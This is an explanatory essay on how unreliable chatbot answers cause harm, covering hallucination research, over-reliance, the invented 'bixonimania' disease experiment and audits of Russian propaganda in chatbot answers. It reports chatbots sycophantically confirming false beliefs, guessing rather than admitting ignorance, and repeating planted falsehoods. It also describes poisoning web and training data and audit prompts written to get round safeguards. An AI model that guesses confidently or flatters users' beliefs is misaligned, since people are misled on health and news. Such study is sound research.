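# How unreliable AI answers do harm: spreading falsehoods, lending false authority, inviting over-reliance and weakening scrutiny

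## What unreliable AI answers do besides being wrong

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude generate answers with a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text which words tend to follow which. Some of their answers are false. When a model makes something up and presents it as fact, such as a scientific paper or court case that doesn't exist, researchers call this hallucination. Misinformation is a broader term for any false information, and disinformation is false information that someone spreads on purpose.

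A false answer does harm only when somebody believes it, acts on it or passes it on. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents and recorded both the harm and the failures that led to it. Where invented material had reached a court, they found that a model had produced the falsehood and a person had submitted it without checking, and they judged that the harm required both failures. One Canadian lawyer who had cited invented cases in a divorce claimed not to have realised that ChatGPT could hallucinate.

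An answer can also mislead without containing a false sentence. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on the ethics of human-like AI, describes how this happens with sycophancy, the tendency of a system to agree with what its user already thinks. A sycophantic reply may imply something untrue without stating it, and a test that scores facts one by one won't detect the false implication.

### Four routes to harm

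The most obvious harm is that a falsehood spreads. For example, a parent might get the wrong dose of a cough syrup from a chatbot and post it in the school group chat. Sometimes the AI system reaches the audience directly. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) opens a discussion of hallucination with this episode.

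An answer can also carry false authority, which is credibility gained from unearned signs of expertise. For example, a student who asks whether a diet works might receive a claim with a journal, volume and page number for an article that does not exist. False authority can also come from the name of a real institution. Şimşek's *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI* recounts that Apple suspended its AI-written summaries of news alerts in January 2025 after the BBC complained of false notifications under the BBC's brand.

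Over-reliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong. For example, a cook might think the oven temperature in a chatbot's chicken recipe looks too low but use it anyway. The error can do harm even if nobody repeats it, and even though the cook knew enough to catch it.

The remaining harm is that the reasons given with an answer can weaken scrutiny, the checking a person does before accepting the answer or passing it on. Suppose a tenant asks whether the landlord may keep the deposit, and the reply sets out five tidy steps, the third of which misstates the law. A tenant who would have questioned a bare "yes" can easily mistake following the argument for checking it.

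A single answer can do harm in several of these ways. The invented article makes the claim about the diet seem authoritative, which discourages the student from checking it at the library, and the student then repeats the claim in an essay.

### Why a fluent answer may be false

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. Nobody labels the sentences true or false, so the model has only examples of fluent writing to learn from. Large models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday can't be worked out that way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all of them wrong.

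The journal version of that work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, contains a proof that some such errors are unavoidable after pretraining. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and the job of sorting one from the other. Any language model can serve as the sorter: take the probability it gives to each statement, and count everything above a set threshold as valid. The theorem then links the two tasks:

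rate of generated errors ≳ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes

The exact version subtracts two correction terms. The first is small when the possible wrong answers far outnumber the right ones, as with birthdays, and the second is small when the model's probabilities fit the text it learned from. For facts without a pattern, sorting right answers from wrong ones is little better than guesswork, so the model will generate errors even if its training text contains none. In a simplified setting, the rate of hallucination is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get the capital of France wrong, because that fact appears so often in the text.

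Developers then train the model further, and much of that work reduces hallucination. On this account, hallucination persists because of how models are scored. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research, gives figures for two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1 percent of the questions, got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent, got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, even though it made nearly three times as many errors. Human raters can have the same effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes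 how the people who grade answers during training often prefer confident, fluent replies to hedged ones.

Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. Shao calls it structurally inevitable, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid it on all inputs. OpenAI rejects the word "inevitable" because a model can decline to answer. Much of the disagreement is about how to define hallucination. Xu and colleagues count any answer that doesn't match the true one, which would include "I don't know". A model that declined to answer whenever it was unsure would invent far less but would also be less useful.

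By late 2026, the best hallucination rates were low but not zero. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported a rate of 4.2 percent for an unreleased Google model on a benchmark of factual questions, the lowest among models that answered at least 45 percent of them correctly. AI systems also still struggled to answer easy questions correctly every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the leading model scored 92.4 percent on a Google DeepMind test of this ability.

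Many chatbots now use retrieval, which means they look up documents while answering and can use and cite them. This helps most with the facts that pretraining handles worst, such as birthdays, since one web page with the right date may be enough. It also gives readers something to check. But a retrieved page can be false, as the microscopic bees showed, and on some topics (data voids) there are few reliable pages to find. Published corrections don't always solve the problem either. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, and got misinformation both before and after it had written about them. Links also help only the people who open them, and Şimşek cites evidence that users are nearly twice as likely to follow a source link when Google shows no AI Overview.

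### Reliance, and the arithmetic of accepted errors

The harm an unreliable answer does depends on the reader. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself, usually leads to over-reliance. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) cites research in which people kept accepting wrong suggestions until designers added deliberate friction, such as prompts to stop and reflect. AI advice also seems to discourage people from admitting ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and accuracy was rewarded. A model that guesses when it should decline to answer can therefore lead its users to guess too.

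The opposite mistake is under-reliance, which means rejecting AI advice that is right. A patient who ignores a correct warning about taking two drugs together, because they think AI makes things up, can also be harmed. Appropriate reliance means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and experimenters have formal measures of how close people come to this.

For over-reliance, a simple relation ties the model's mistakes to the user's checking:

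accepted errors = error rate × share of errors not caught

In a hypothetical example, a tool is wrong 10 percent of the time and its users catch half the errors, so they accept wrong answers 5 percent of the time. If the developer halves the error rate to 5 percent but users stop catching errors, they still accept just as many wrong answers.

Someone who has seen a tool get forty answers right has less reason to check the forty-first, so when the error rate falls, a larger share of the remaining errors may go uncaught. The number of uncaught errors also depends on how many answers the tool gives.

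| Made-up case | Answers used | Error rate | Errors not caught | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker tool, some checking | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 50 |
| Better tool, no checking | 1,000 | 5% | 100% | 50 |
| Better tool, no checking, ten times the use | 10,000 | 5% | 100% | 500 |
| Better tool, some checking, ten times the use | 10,000 | 5% | 50% | 250 |

In the last row, the tool has improved and people check as carefully as in the first, yet five times as many errors get through. To hold the total at 50 with ten times the use, the accepted share would have to fall from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. Use is growing quickly. Şimşek cites survey figures in which weekly use of AI-powered search and retrieval tools doubled within a year, to 24 percent of the general population by December 2025. The number of correct answers also grows with use, and a count of errors alone leaves out that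 benefit.

The relation also leaves out under-reliance. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that people use a tool for 1,000 questions, that it is wrong on 50 of them, and that they reject a tenth of the 950 right answers. They lose 95 good answers, which may harm them more than the errors would have. The relation also counts all errors equally, though some are more serious than others. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with a false figure for how much weight an elevator can carry, which is dangerous if it is too high.

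### How researchers classify the harms

Three recent classifications of these harms draw on different material. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways AI could weaken society's capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well. AI can persuade and manipulate people, whether through deliberate misuse or through unintended effects such as sycophancy. It invites cognitive offloading, in which people hand over mental work to a tool, and this may weaken the skills they stop using. It also creates feedback loops, in which people and AI systems draw on each other's output and the range of ideas narrows.

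Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University derived their categories from the 499 incidents, which they took from two public databases. They sorted the harms into 41 kinds and, separately, the failures behind them into 14. Hallucination is one of the failures, with 56 incidents, and the spread of misconceptions and false beliefs is one of the harms, with 68. Because the lists are separate, one failure can be linked to many harms or to none.

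Shao considers only hallucination, which the paper treats as misinformation without intent. People spread falsehoods out of bias, self-interest or a wish to deceive, whereas a language model has no beliefs and no aim to mislead. Shao therefore looks separately at how a system produces falsehoods (supply) and why people accept them (demand). Shao suspects that people accept them mainly because of their fluent, authoritative tone, but says that the tone's persuasive power still needs testing.

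The classifications disagree about what hallucination is. Shao is also inconsistent, calling it a distinct form of misinformation in the essay's opening but conceptually different from misinformation in the conclusion. Shao's working definition of misinformation, any content that contradicts the best available evidence, includes hallucination. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by treating hallucination as a cause. This is more useful for tracing harm, because the same invented court case can be thrown away or put before a judge.

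They also differ over intent. Shao is concerned with unintended falsehoods, while malicious use was by far the most common failure in the Carnegie Mellon data, with 198 incidents. But many of those incidents involved deepfakes, meaning faked images, video or voices of real people. Among systems that produce text, hallucination was a prevalent failure. It was also the failure most often linked to harm to the people using the system, although most incidents in the data hurt people who had not used it.

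The widest gap concerns slow harms. Cognitive offloading is one of the three mechanisms in Yang and colleagues, yet Li and colleagues recorded over-reliance as a harm in only one incident. That count is a poor measure of how common over-reliance is. The databases define an incident as a single event, so a skill that fades over two years is unlikely to appear in them, and people who use AI at work against the rules have good reason to hide it. Better evidence has to come from studies that follow people directly. Much of this evidence is still correlational, such as the link between frequent AI use and weaker critical thinking in Gerlich's work, cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). But *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials in which AI help made people give up sooner and do worse on their own.

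## An invented disease that chatbots described as real

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, made up an eye disease called bixonimania to see whether chatbots would repeat it. The disease supposedly caused sore eyes and pink or darkened eyelids in people who spent too long in front of screens. By the time the journal Nature reported the experiment in April 2026, several chatbots had described the disease as real, and a medical journal had published a paper that mentioned it.

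The idea came from her teaching. She told Rachel Feltman in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, an interview for Scientific American, that few of her students knew where a language model's training text comes from. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has been copying pages from the public web since 2007. She wanted a case students could follow from the first loose mention of a condition to a chatbot's answer, and she expected some filter to stop it along the way.

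### From blog post to chatbot in four weeks

On 15 March 2024, Osmanovic Thunström published two posts about the disease on the blogging site Medium. According to aicentral's newsletter *Bixonimania*, the posts presented it as a form of periorbital melanosis, or dark skin around the eyes, caused by blue light. On 13 April, Microsoft's Copilot called it "indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to "excessive exposure to blue light". Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* quotes both answers and reports that ChatGPT was telling users that month whether their symptoms might mean they had it.

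Two scientific-looking papers then appeared on Preprints.org, where researchers post work before other experts have reviewed it. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), posted on 26 April, describes software that recognised the disease from photographs of eyelids with 92 percent accuracy. *Bixonimania* (2024), posted on 6 May, describes a randomised trial in which four weeks of blue light turned people's eyelids pinker.

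Perplexity, a search engine that answers in prose, gave a user a figure of one person in 90,000 for how many people the disease affected. The same figure is in the abstract of the first preprint, so Perplexity almost certainly took it from there, even though it looks like a typical hallucination. Developers can reduce hallucination by making a model keep closer to its sources, but that would not have helped here, because the answer already matched its source and the source was false.

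Copilot and Gemini described the disease on 13 April, when there were only informal posts about it to find. Osmanovic Thunström submitted the first preprint on 15 April, and it went online eleven days later. Many accounts of the experiment suggest that the chatbots were fooled because the disease looked like science, but that can't explain these first answers.

The posts probably reached the chatbots through retrieval. Four weeks is very little time for a developer to collect new text, train a model on it and release it, whereas a chatbot that searches the web can use a page as soon as a search engine lists it. The word "bixonimania" was an extreme case of a data void, because nobody else had ever used it and a search for it could return only her pages.

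The questions may also have contributed. Copilot's "indeed" suggests that the user had already named the disease, and a model can elaborate on a made-up term without having found anything about it. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* reports that, in an earlier study of false details in medical questions, a single misleading phrase could prompt a confident wrong answer. Gemini's answer is harder to explain this way, since the posts gave blue light as the cause, though some of the questions put to the chatbots also mentioned blue light. It would have helped to separate the explanations if the researchers had also asked the same chatbots, in the same words, about a second invented disease that nobody had posted about.

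### The warnings in the papers

Osmanovic Thunström filled both preprints with signs that they were fake. Some are jokes that anyone would notice, while others take a little knowledge of medicine or physics to spot.

| Warning | Where it is | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| The ending "-mania" | Both titles | Doctors use it for psychiatric conditions, not eye diseases |
| Lead author Lazljiv Izgubljenovic | Both papers | The name means roughly "lying loser" |
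| "Blue light" of 500–700 nanometres | Both abstracts | Those wavelengths run from green to red |
| Skin types Q and Z | Second abstract | The real Fitzpatrick scale runs from I to VI |
| An "r-BS design" | Second title | She has explained it as "real BS" |
| "this entire paper is made up" | First paper, results | Plain statement |
| "Fifty made-up individuals" | Second paper, methods | Plain statement |
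| A source marked "Fictional Reference" | First paper, reference list | Plain statement |
| Money from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation | End of both papers | Sideshow Bob is a villain in The Simpsons |
| Thanks for the use of a lab on the USS Enterprise | End of the first paper | The ship is from Star Trek |

The participant counts in *Bixonimania* are also inconsistent. The abstract describes fifty participants split between two groups, but a table further down lists fifty in each.

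Anyone who read either paper in full could hardly miss all of this. But neither abstract plainly states that the work is fake, and a chatbot or a hurried researcher may see little more than the abstract. The only clues there are the technical ones. A large language model can usually give the wavelengths of blue light when asked, so the chatbots that used the papers probably had the information needed to spot the problem. They repeated the claim without checking it against that information.

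### Whether professional-looking text is more convincing

The academic format can't explain the first answers, but it may have made later ones worse. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested the effect of medical style in an early 2026 study in The Lancet Digital Health. They gave 20 language models text containing a false medical claim and asked them to identify anything incorrect or fabricated. They ran 3.4 million prompts, according to *Large language models and misinformation*, a commentary from The Lancet.

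The false claims came in three kinds of text. Physicians added one false recommendation to each of a set of real discharge notes, the summaries that hospitals write when patients go home. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, one of these recommendations was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus drink cold milk, and several models treated it as ordinary guidance. The researchers also used 140 health myths from online forums and 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians. They presented each item once in neutral wording and again in ten versions that each used a named logical fallacy, such as an appeal to authority ("a senior doctor says so") or popularity ("everyone knows this").

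The models accepted the false claim nearly a third of the time when it was worded neutrally. They accepted it close to half the time in the discharge notes and much less often in the forum posts. Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, told Mount Sinai that how a claim is worded influences these models more than whether it is true.

The comparison between notes and posts doesn't prove that much, because the claims differed as well as the style. The forum myths included putting garlic in the rectum, which is easier to recognise as false than advice to avoid citrus fruit before a laboratory test. The physicians' scenarios also give some reason to doubt Klang's conclusion, because they were clinical text too, yet the models seldom accepted the false claims in them.

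The ten reworded versions are better evidence because only the argument around the claim changed. An appeal to authority made the models more likely to accept the claim, so signs of expertise do seem to help a falsehood gain acceptance. Most of the fallacies, however, either lowered acceptance or made no clear difference. An appeal to popularity, for example, cut acceptance from nearly a third to about one in eight.

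Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) accepted false claims more than 45 percent of the time on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually stayed below 25 percent. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was the least susceptible. Models trained specially for medicine did worse than general ones. Much stronger models had come out by late 2026, so the study's overall rate is a poor guide to how often leading chatbots accept false claims today. The finding about authority may hold for longer, because it concerns what leads a model to accept a claim rather than how much information it learned in training.

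The study is relevant to bixonimania because retrieval also adds text to a model's input. If models accept claims more readily from a page styled as a medical paper than from a blog post, then the preprints made the disease more credible than the posts did. But nobody has tested this with bixonimania itself.

### Into a medical journal

On 27 November 2024, the peer-reviewed journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of dark circles around the eyes. The paper cited one of the fake preprints and described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition, with research on the mechanism under way. Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, after Nature asked about it.

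Osmanovic Thunström suspects that the authors used an AI tool to gather references and didn't read them. That is plausible, but they could also have found the preprint through Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, which listed it, according to Upworthy's *A researcher published a paper on a made-up disease*. Either way, the authors can't have read the preprint closely, and the reviewers and editors didn't catch the mistake.

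Scientific papers increasingly cite works that do not exist, and a journal can catch many of these references by looking them up. This reference would have passed that check because the preprint existed and had a title, a date and a permanent identifier. Someone would have had to open the preprint to see the problem.

The citation gave the disease a new kind of false authority. Until then, anyone who looked for support would have found blog posts and unreviewed preprints, but now they could also find a peer-reviewed article by real researchers about real patients. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that this made language models more likely to treat the condition as real. If she is right, it is an example of the feedback loops that Yang and colleagues describe. Her account fits the order of events, but she doesn't compare chatbots' answers before and after November 2024, and chatbots had already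 described the disease before a journal article cited it.

### Answers that depended on the question

Whether a user heard about bixonimania depended heavily on how the conversation went. When Osmanovic Thunström described only pink eyelids, the chatbot sensibly suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. She ruled out the likelier diagnoses by saying that she wasn't in pain and rejecting the other suggestions. She then mentioned the disease's supposed cause, long hours at a screen, and said she was thinking of buying blue-light glasses. The chatbot suggested other kinds of skin darkening before it suggested bixonimania.

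A user who asked about the disease by name could get a chatbot to describe it as real in one step. Confirming a false belief that the user already has is a different failure from offering a false diagnosis to somebody who has never heard of the disease. The false confirmation is easier to produce, but few people would think to ask about a disease that hardly anyone had heard of.

Answers also changed over time. Osmanovic Thunström has screenshots in which Copilot and Gemini still treat bixonimania as a recently proposed or described condition, according to Upworthy. After Nature's report, several systems began to give correct answers. Once Nature and other outlets had written about the hoax, a search for the word returned pages that explained it, filling the data void. Most medical falsehoods never get an article in Nature, so these correct answers may be little guide to how well the systems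 would handle the next invented disease.

### What a planted falsehood can measure

Because "bixonimania" was a new word with one known origin, its path into chatbots' answers could be traced. Mapmakers have long used the same principle, drawing streets that don't exist to catch anyone who copies their maps. Ordinary medical myths have many sources, so when a chatbot repeats one, nobody can tell where it came from. The tracing can be precise, as the match between Perplexity's figure and the abstract shows, and the dates were enough to reject a popular explanation of the first answers. The method also shows how little effort it takes to spread a false story. Osmanovic Thunström ran no mass campaign, unlike the states that deliberately publish propaganda where chatbots will find it.

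The experiment can't show how often the harm occurred. To estimate that, we would need to know how many people asked about sore or discoloured eyelids, what share of them heard about bixonimania, what share believed it, and what share then did something that hurt them. The experiment shows only that the share who heard about bixonimania was above zero. The team set out to get the answers in the screenshots, so they don't show how often an ordinary patient would have got the same answer.

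Some of the coverage filled that gap with its own numbers. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article for nurses, says in its headline that ChatGPT diagnosed the condition "to thousands". A widely shared thread in May 2026 put the figure at 40 million, but aicentral points out that this was OpenAI's estimate of daily use of ChatGPT for all kinds of health questions.

The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents also lists the case. Its entry, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, classes it as an incident that harmed health. The entry's AI-generated explanation refers to possible anxiety and inappropriate health decisions but identifies no patient, and the other accounts do not report an injured patient either. Measuring harm by counting incidents would therefore include this case, although the evidence is of false answers rather than injuries.

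### Whether it was right to plant it

As precautions, Osmanovic Thunström worked with an ethics adviser, consulted physicians and patients, and chose a mild condition. She objects to people citing AI-generated references without reading them, and has said that the experiment was never meant to show that language models have no place in medicine. She admits that AI summaries of her own papers have misled her.

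Even so, the papers contained advice that could have hurt someone. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* states that doctors often confuse the disease with conjunctivitis and that most people recover after two weeks of wearing glasses that filter blue light. A person with an infected eye who got that advice from a chatbot might have bought the glasses and waited. The danger was probably small, since some chatbots also recommended seeing an eye doctor. But the warnings in the papers would not have protected this person, who would have seen only the chatbot's answer.

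The experiment also harmed research. The Cureus paper, which was about real patients, was retracted over a citation its authors should have checked. The preprints had served their first purpose by the end of April 2024, when chatbots had already described the disease as real, but Preprints.org didn't withdraw *Bixonimania* until 10 April 2026, three days after Nature's report. A planned end date would have limited the exposure, although an early one would also have prevented the experiment's most surprising result, the disease's appearance in a journal.

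Omar and colleagues avoided the problem by putting their false claims directly into the prompts, where no patient or search engine could find them. This let them repeat the test millions of times and calculate rates. But a closed test can't show a falsehood travelling from a blog to a chatbot and into a journal. Researchers could compromise by building a private collection of documents, planting the falsehood there and letting chatbots search it. That would allow proper controls and expose no patients, but it would still leave out the human authors and reviewers who let bixonimania through.

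## State propaganda in chatbot answers about the news

An invented disease appeared in chatbots' answers after one researcher wrote two blog posts about it. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian propaganda, published 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone. Several groups have since tried to measure how often chatbots repeat such propaganda when people ask about the news. Their results range from 5 to about 70 percent of answers, largely because they asked different kinds of questions and counted different things as failures.

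### The Pravda network

Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) drew wide attention to the network in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. They work for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. According to their full report, republished by the AI Incident Database (2025), the network launched in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network is separate from the older news site Pravda.ru.

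The network copies its stories from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials, and publishes them in dozens of languages on sites such as NATO.news-pravda.com. In August 2026 the Estonian blog Propastop examined 1,799 articles from the network's Estonian branch and found material from state media, military bloggers and anonymous Telegram channels published under Estonian branding (Global Disinformation Index [GDI], 2026).

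Hardly anyone reads these sites. One of the English-language ones averaged 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. Yet the network was publishing about 10,000 articles a day. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, suggested that the articles were meant for machines. It used the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with text so that large language models will repeat it.

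The evidence that the Pravda network intends to influence chatbots is suggestive. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that propagandists had the idea, but he was not speaking for the network. A site might also publish many articles for few readers because machine copying and translation cost little, or because Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

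### Two routes into an answer

The network's articles could reach a chatbot's answer through training data or, as the bixonimania posts probably did, through retrieval. A developer can block a chatbot from retrieving a site's pages. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the DFRLab research group at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, explains that material a model has already learned is much harder to remove, because the developer has to retrain the model.

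Pravda articles can also reach chatbots indirectly, through Wikipedia. DFRLab's earlier investigation, *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), found Wikipedia contributors citing Pravda sites. Developers commonly train models on Wikipedia, so blocking the Pravda sites would not keep out everything they publish.

To look for the network in training data, DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public web archive. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny share of an archive that collects about 2 billion items a month, but on an obscure topic a few articles may be most of what exists. The site makes copying easy by giving crawlers a list of its pages. Many sites run by Glassbridge, a Chinese operation, are hard to copy, apparently by accident. Their text appears only after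 a browser runs a script, which Common Crawl's software doesn't do, so the archive has empty pages.

Developers filter their training data, so a page in the Common Crawl archive may never reach a model. DFRLab therefore tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that continues a text instead of answering questions. The researchers gave it the opening of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model produced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model couldn't reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

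This test can't show whether any model has learned from the Pravda network. Llama 3.1's training text ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, and by April 2026 the model was about two generations old. Even a model that can recite RT's article may still answer correctly when asked whether the laboratories exist. DFRLab's conclusion that propaganda has already compromised training data is fair for RT's article but remains a prediction for Pravda.

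There is experimental evidence that state propaganda in training data can affect a chatbot's answers. In *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, researchers trained a Llama 2 model further on state-coordinated media, and its answers became more favourable. Developers can filter out such material before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed sites under EU sanctions and the Pravda network from its training text.

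### How NewsGuard arrived at a third

For the March 2025 audit, NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread and put each one to ten chatbots in three ways. Its researchers asked about the claim neutrally (an "innocent" prompt), asked about it as if it were true (a "leading" prompt), and tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation (a "malign" prompt), sometimes by including instructions for getting round its safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55 percent repeated the false claim, 48.22 percent debunked it and 18.22 percent did neither.

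The published figures combine the three kinds of question, so the rate for people who just want to know whether something happened could be well below a third. The audit also doesn't show that the network caused the false answers. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to its articles, and a chatbot could have found the same claim on the site the network copied it from, or accepted it from the wording of a leading question.

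NewsGuard repeated its general audit of false claims in the news every month. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that the share of false answers rose from 18 percent in August 2024 to 35 percent in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero. NewsGuard attributes both changes to the addition of web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent events but sometimes turned up false pages.

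The headline leaves out an improvement. If the remaining answers were debunks, as in the March audit, then correct answers also became more common:

| Outcome | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim (the remainder) | 51% | 65% |
| False claims as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

The last row adjusts for the fall in refusals, and it shows the error rate rising by about a third instead of doubling. Some of the rise may also come from changes in the questions, because the audits follow the news. Whether users were better off with fewer refusals depends on what they did after a refusal. Someone who then read a reliable newspaper lost little, but the chatbot might have served people better if they would otherwise have turned to a Telegram channel.

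### Grooming or data voids

One explanation for the false answers is grooming, meaning that chatbots repeat propaganda because Russia has flooded the web with it. The rival explanation is that chatbots repeat it when a question falls in a data void, a topic on which they find little else to use. Researchers first used the term "data void" for search engines, which have the same problem.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) compared the two explanations. On 22 April 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Three questions were about broad claims that journalists had already debunked, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. Five came from NewsGuard's audit. The other five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites, including one about 13 Pentagon-supervised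 weapons laboratories in Armenia. If flooding worked in general, Pravda links should appear in answers to all three groups of questions.

Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5 percent, supported the false claim, and 34, or 8 percent, linked to a Pravda site. Of those 34, 14 were among the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions, 20 were among the 160 answers to the obscure questions, and none were among the 96 answers about widely debunked claims. Most of the answers with links cast doubt on the claim or rejected it, and only four used the link as support.

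The averages combine very different results from the four chatbots. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that linked to the Pravda network, more than a quarter of all its answers. Gemini never linked to the network, but it gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Gemini would therefore rank among the safest of the four in an audit that counted only links, but last in one that counted only false answers.

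The results fit the data-void explanation, but they don't rule out grooming. Flooding should have the most effect on topics few others have written about, so successful grooming through retrieval would also show up mainly on obscure topics. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on them, whereas the Pravda network copies pro-Kremlin stories whether or not Western media have covered the subject. That is a reasonable argument about the network's strategy, but it matters less to the person who gets the false answer.

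Propagandists can also create a data void by making something up. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes a Russian state media report that a Danish fighter pilot named Jepp Hansen died in a January 2025 strike while training Ukrainian forces. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor, but several chatbots repeated the story. As with bixonimania, a search could at first find little except the invention, and in a case like this both explanations are right.

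Later models still repeated claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media had hardly covered, a gap in coverage known as a data void. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large with questions about such claims. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims and repeated the claim in about 70 percent of them, though many of those answers attributed the claim to Russia or cast doubt on it. Mistral presented a claim as true in about a third of all its answers, and Claude in about a fifth.

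One of GDI's questions, which it put to Mistral eight times, was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not. Some answers said there was no evidence, some reported Russia's claim with or without a warning, and some stated the capture as fact. A user who asked only once could not have known that asking again might produce the opposite answer.

### Compared with ordinary search

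A chatbot's error rate means little unless we know what people would have found without it. With NewsGuard's help, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with search engines. The team took 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran that had appeared since December 2025, and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines.

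On average, the chatbots debunked the false narrative about three-quarters of the time. For example, all six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete failure, and anything in between was "muddled".

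Meta AI gave one of the muddled answers when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had published no such story. The real source was a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI's caveat that it couldn't find official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph. Someone who read only the first paragraph would have come away with a false claim and the name of a respected magazine to support it.

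For the comparison with search, NPR counted only complete failures. A search engine failed when every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The rule was lenient to both, since one good link was enough for a search engine to pass, even if most people would never click on it, and muddled chatbot answers didn't count as failures. One of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised the search engines' average failure rate.

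AI summaries above the search results did worse than both. They debunked most of the claims but failed completely more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries usually debunked the claim, while Microsoft Bing's usually didn't. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result rests on fewer than 15 answers. People can't always choose the better tool, because Google's users can't turn its summaries off.

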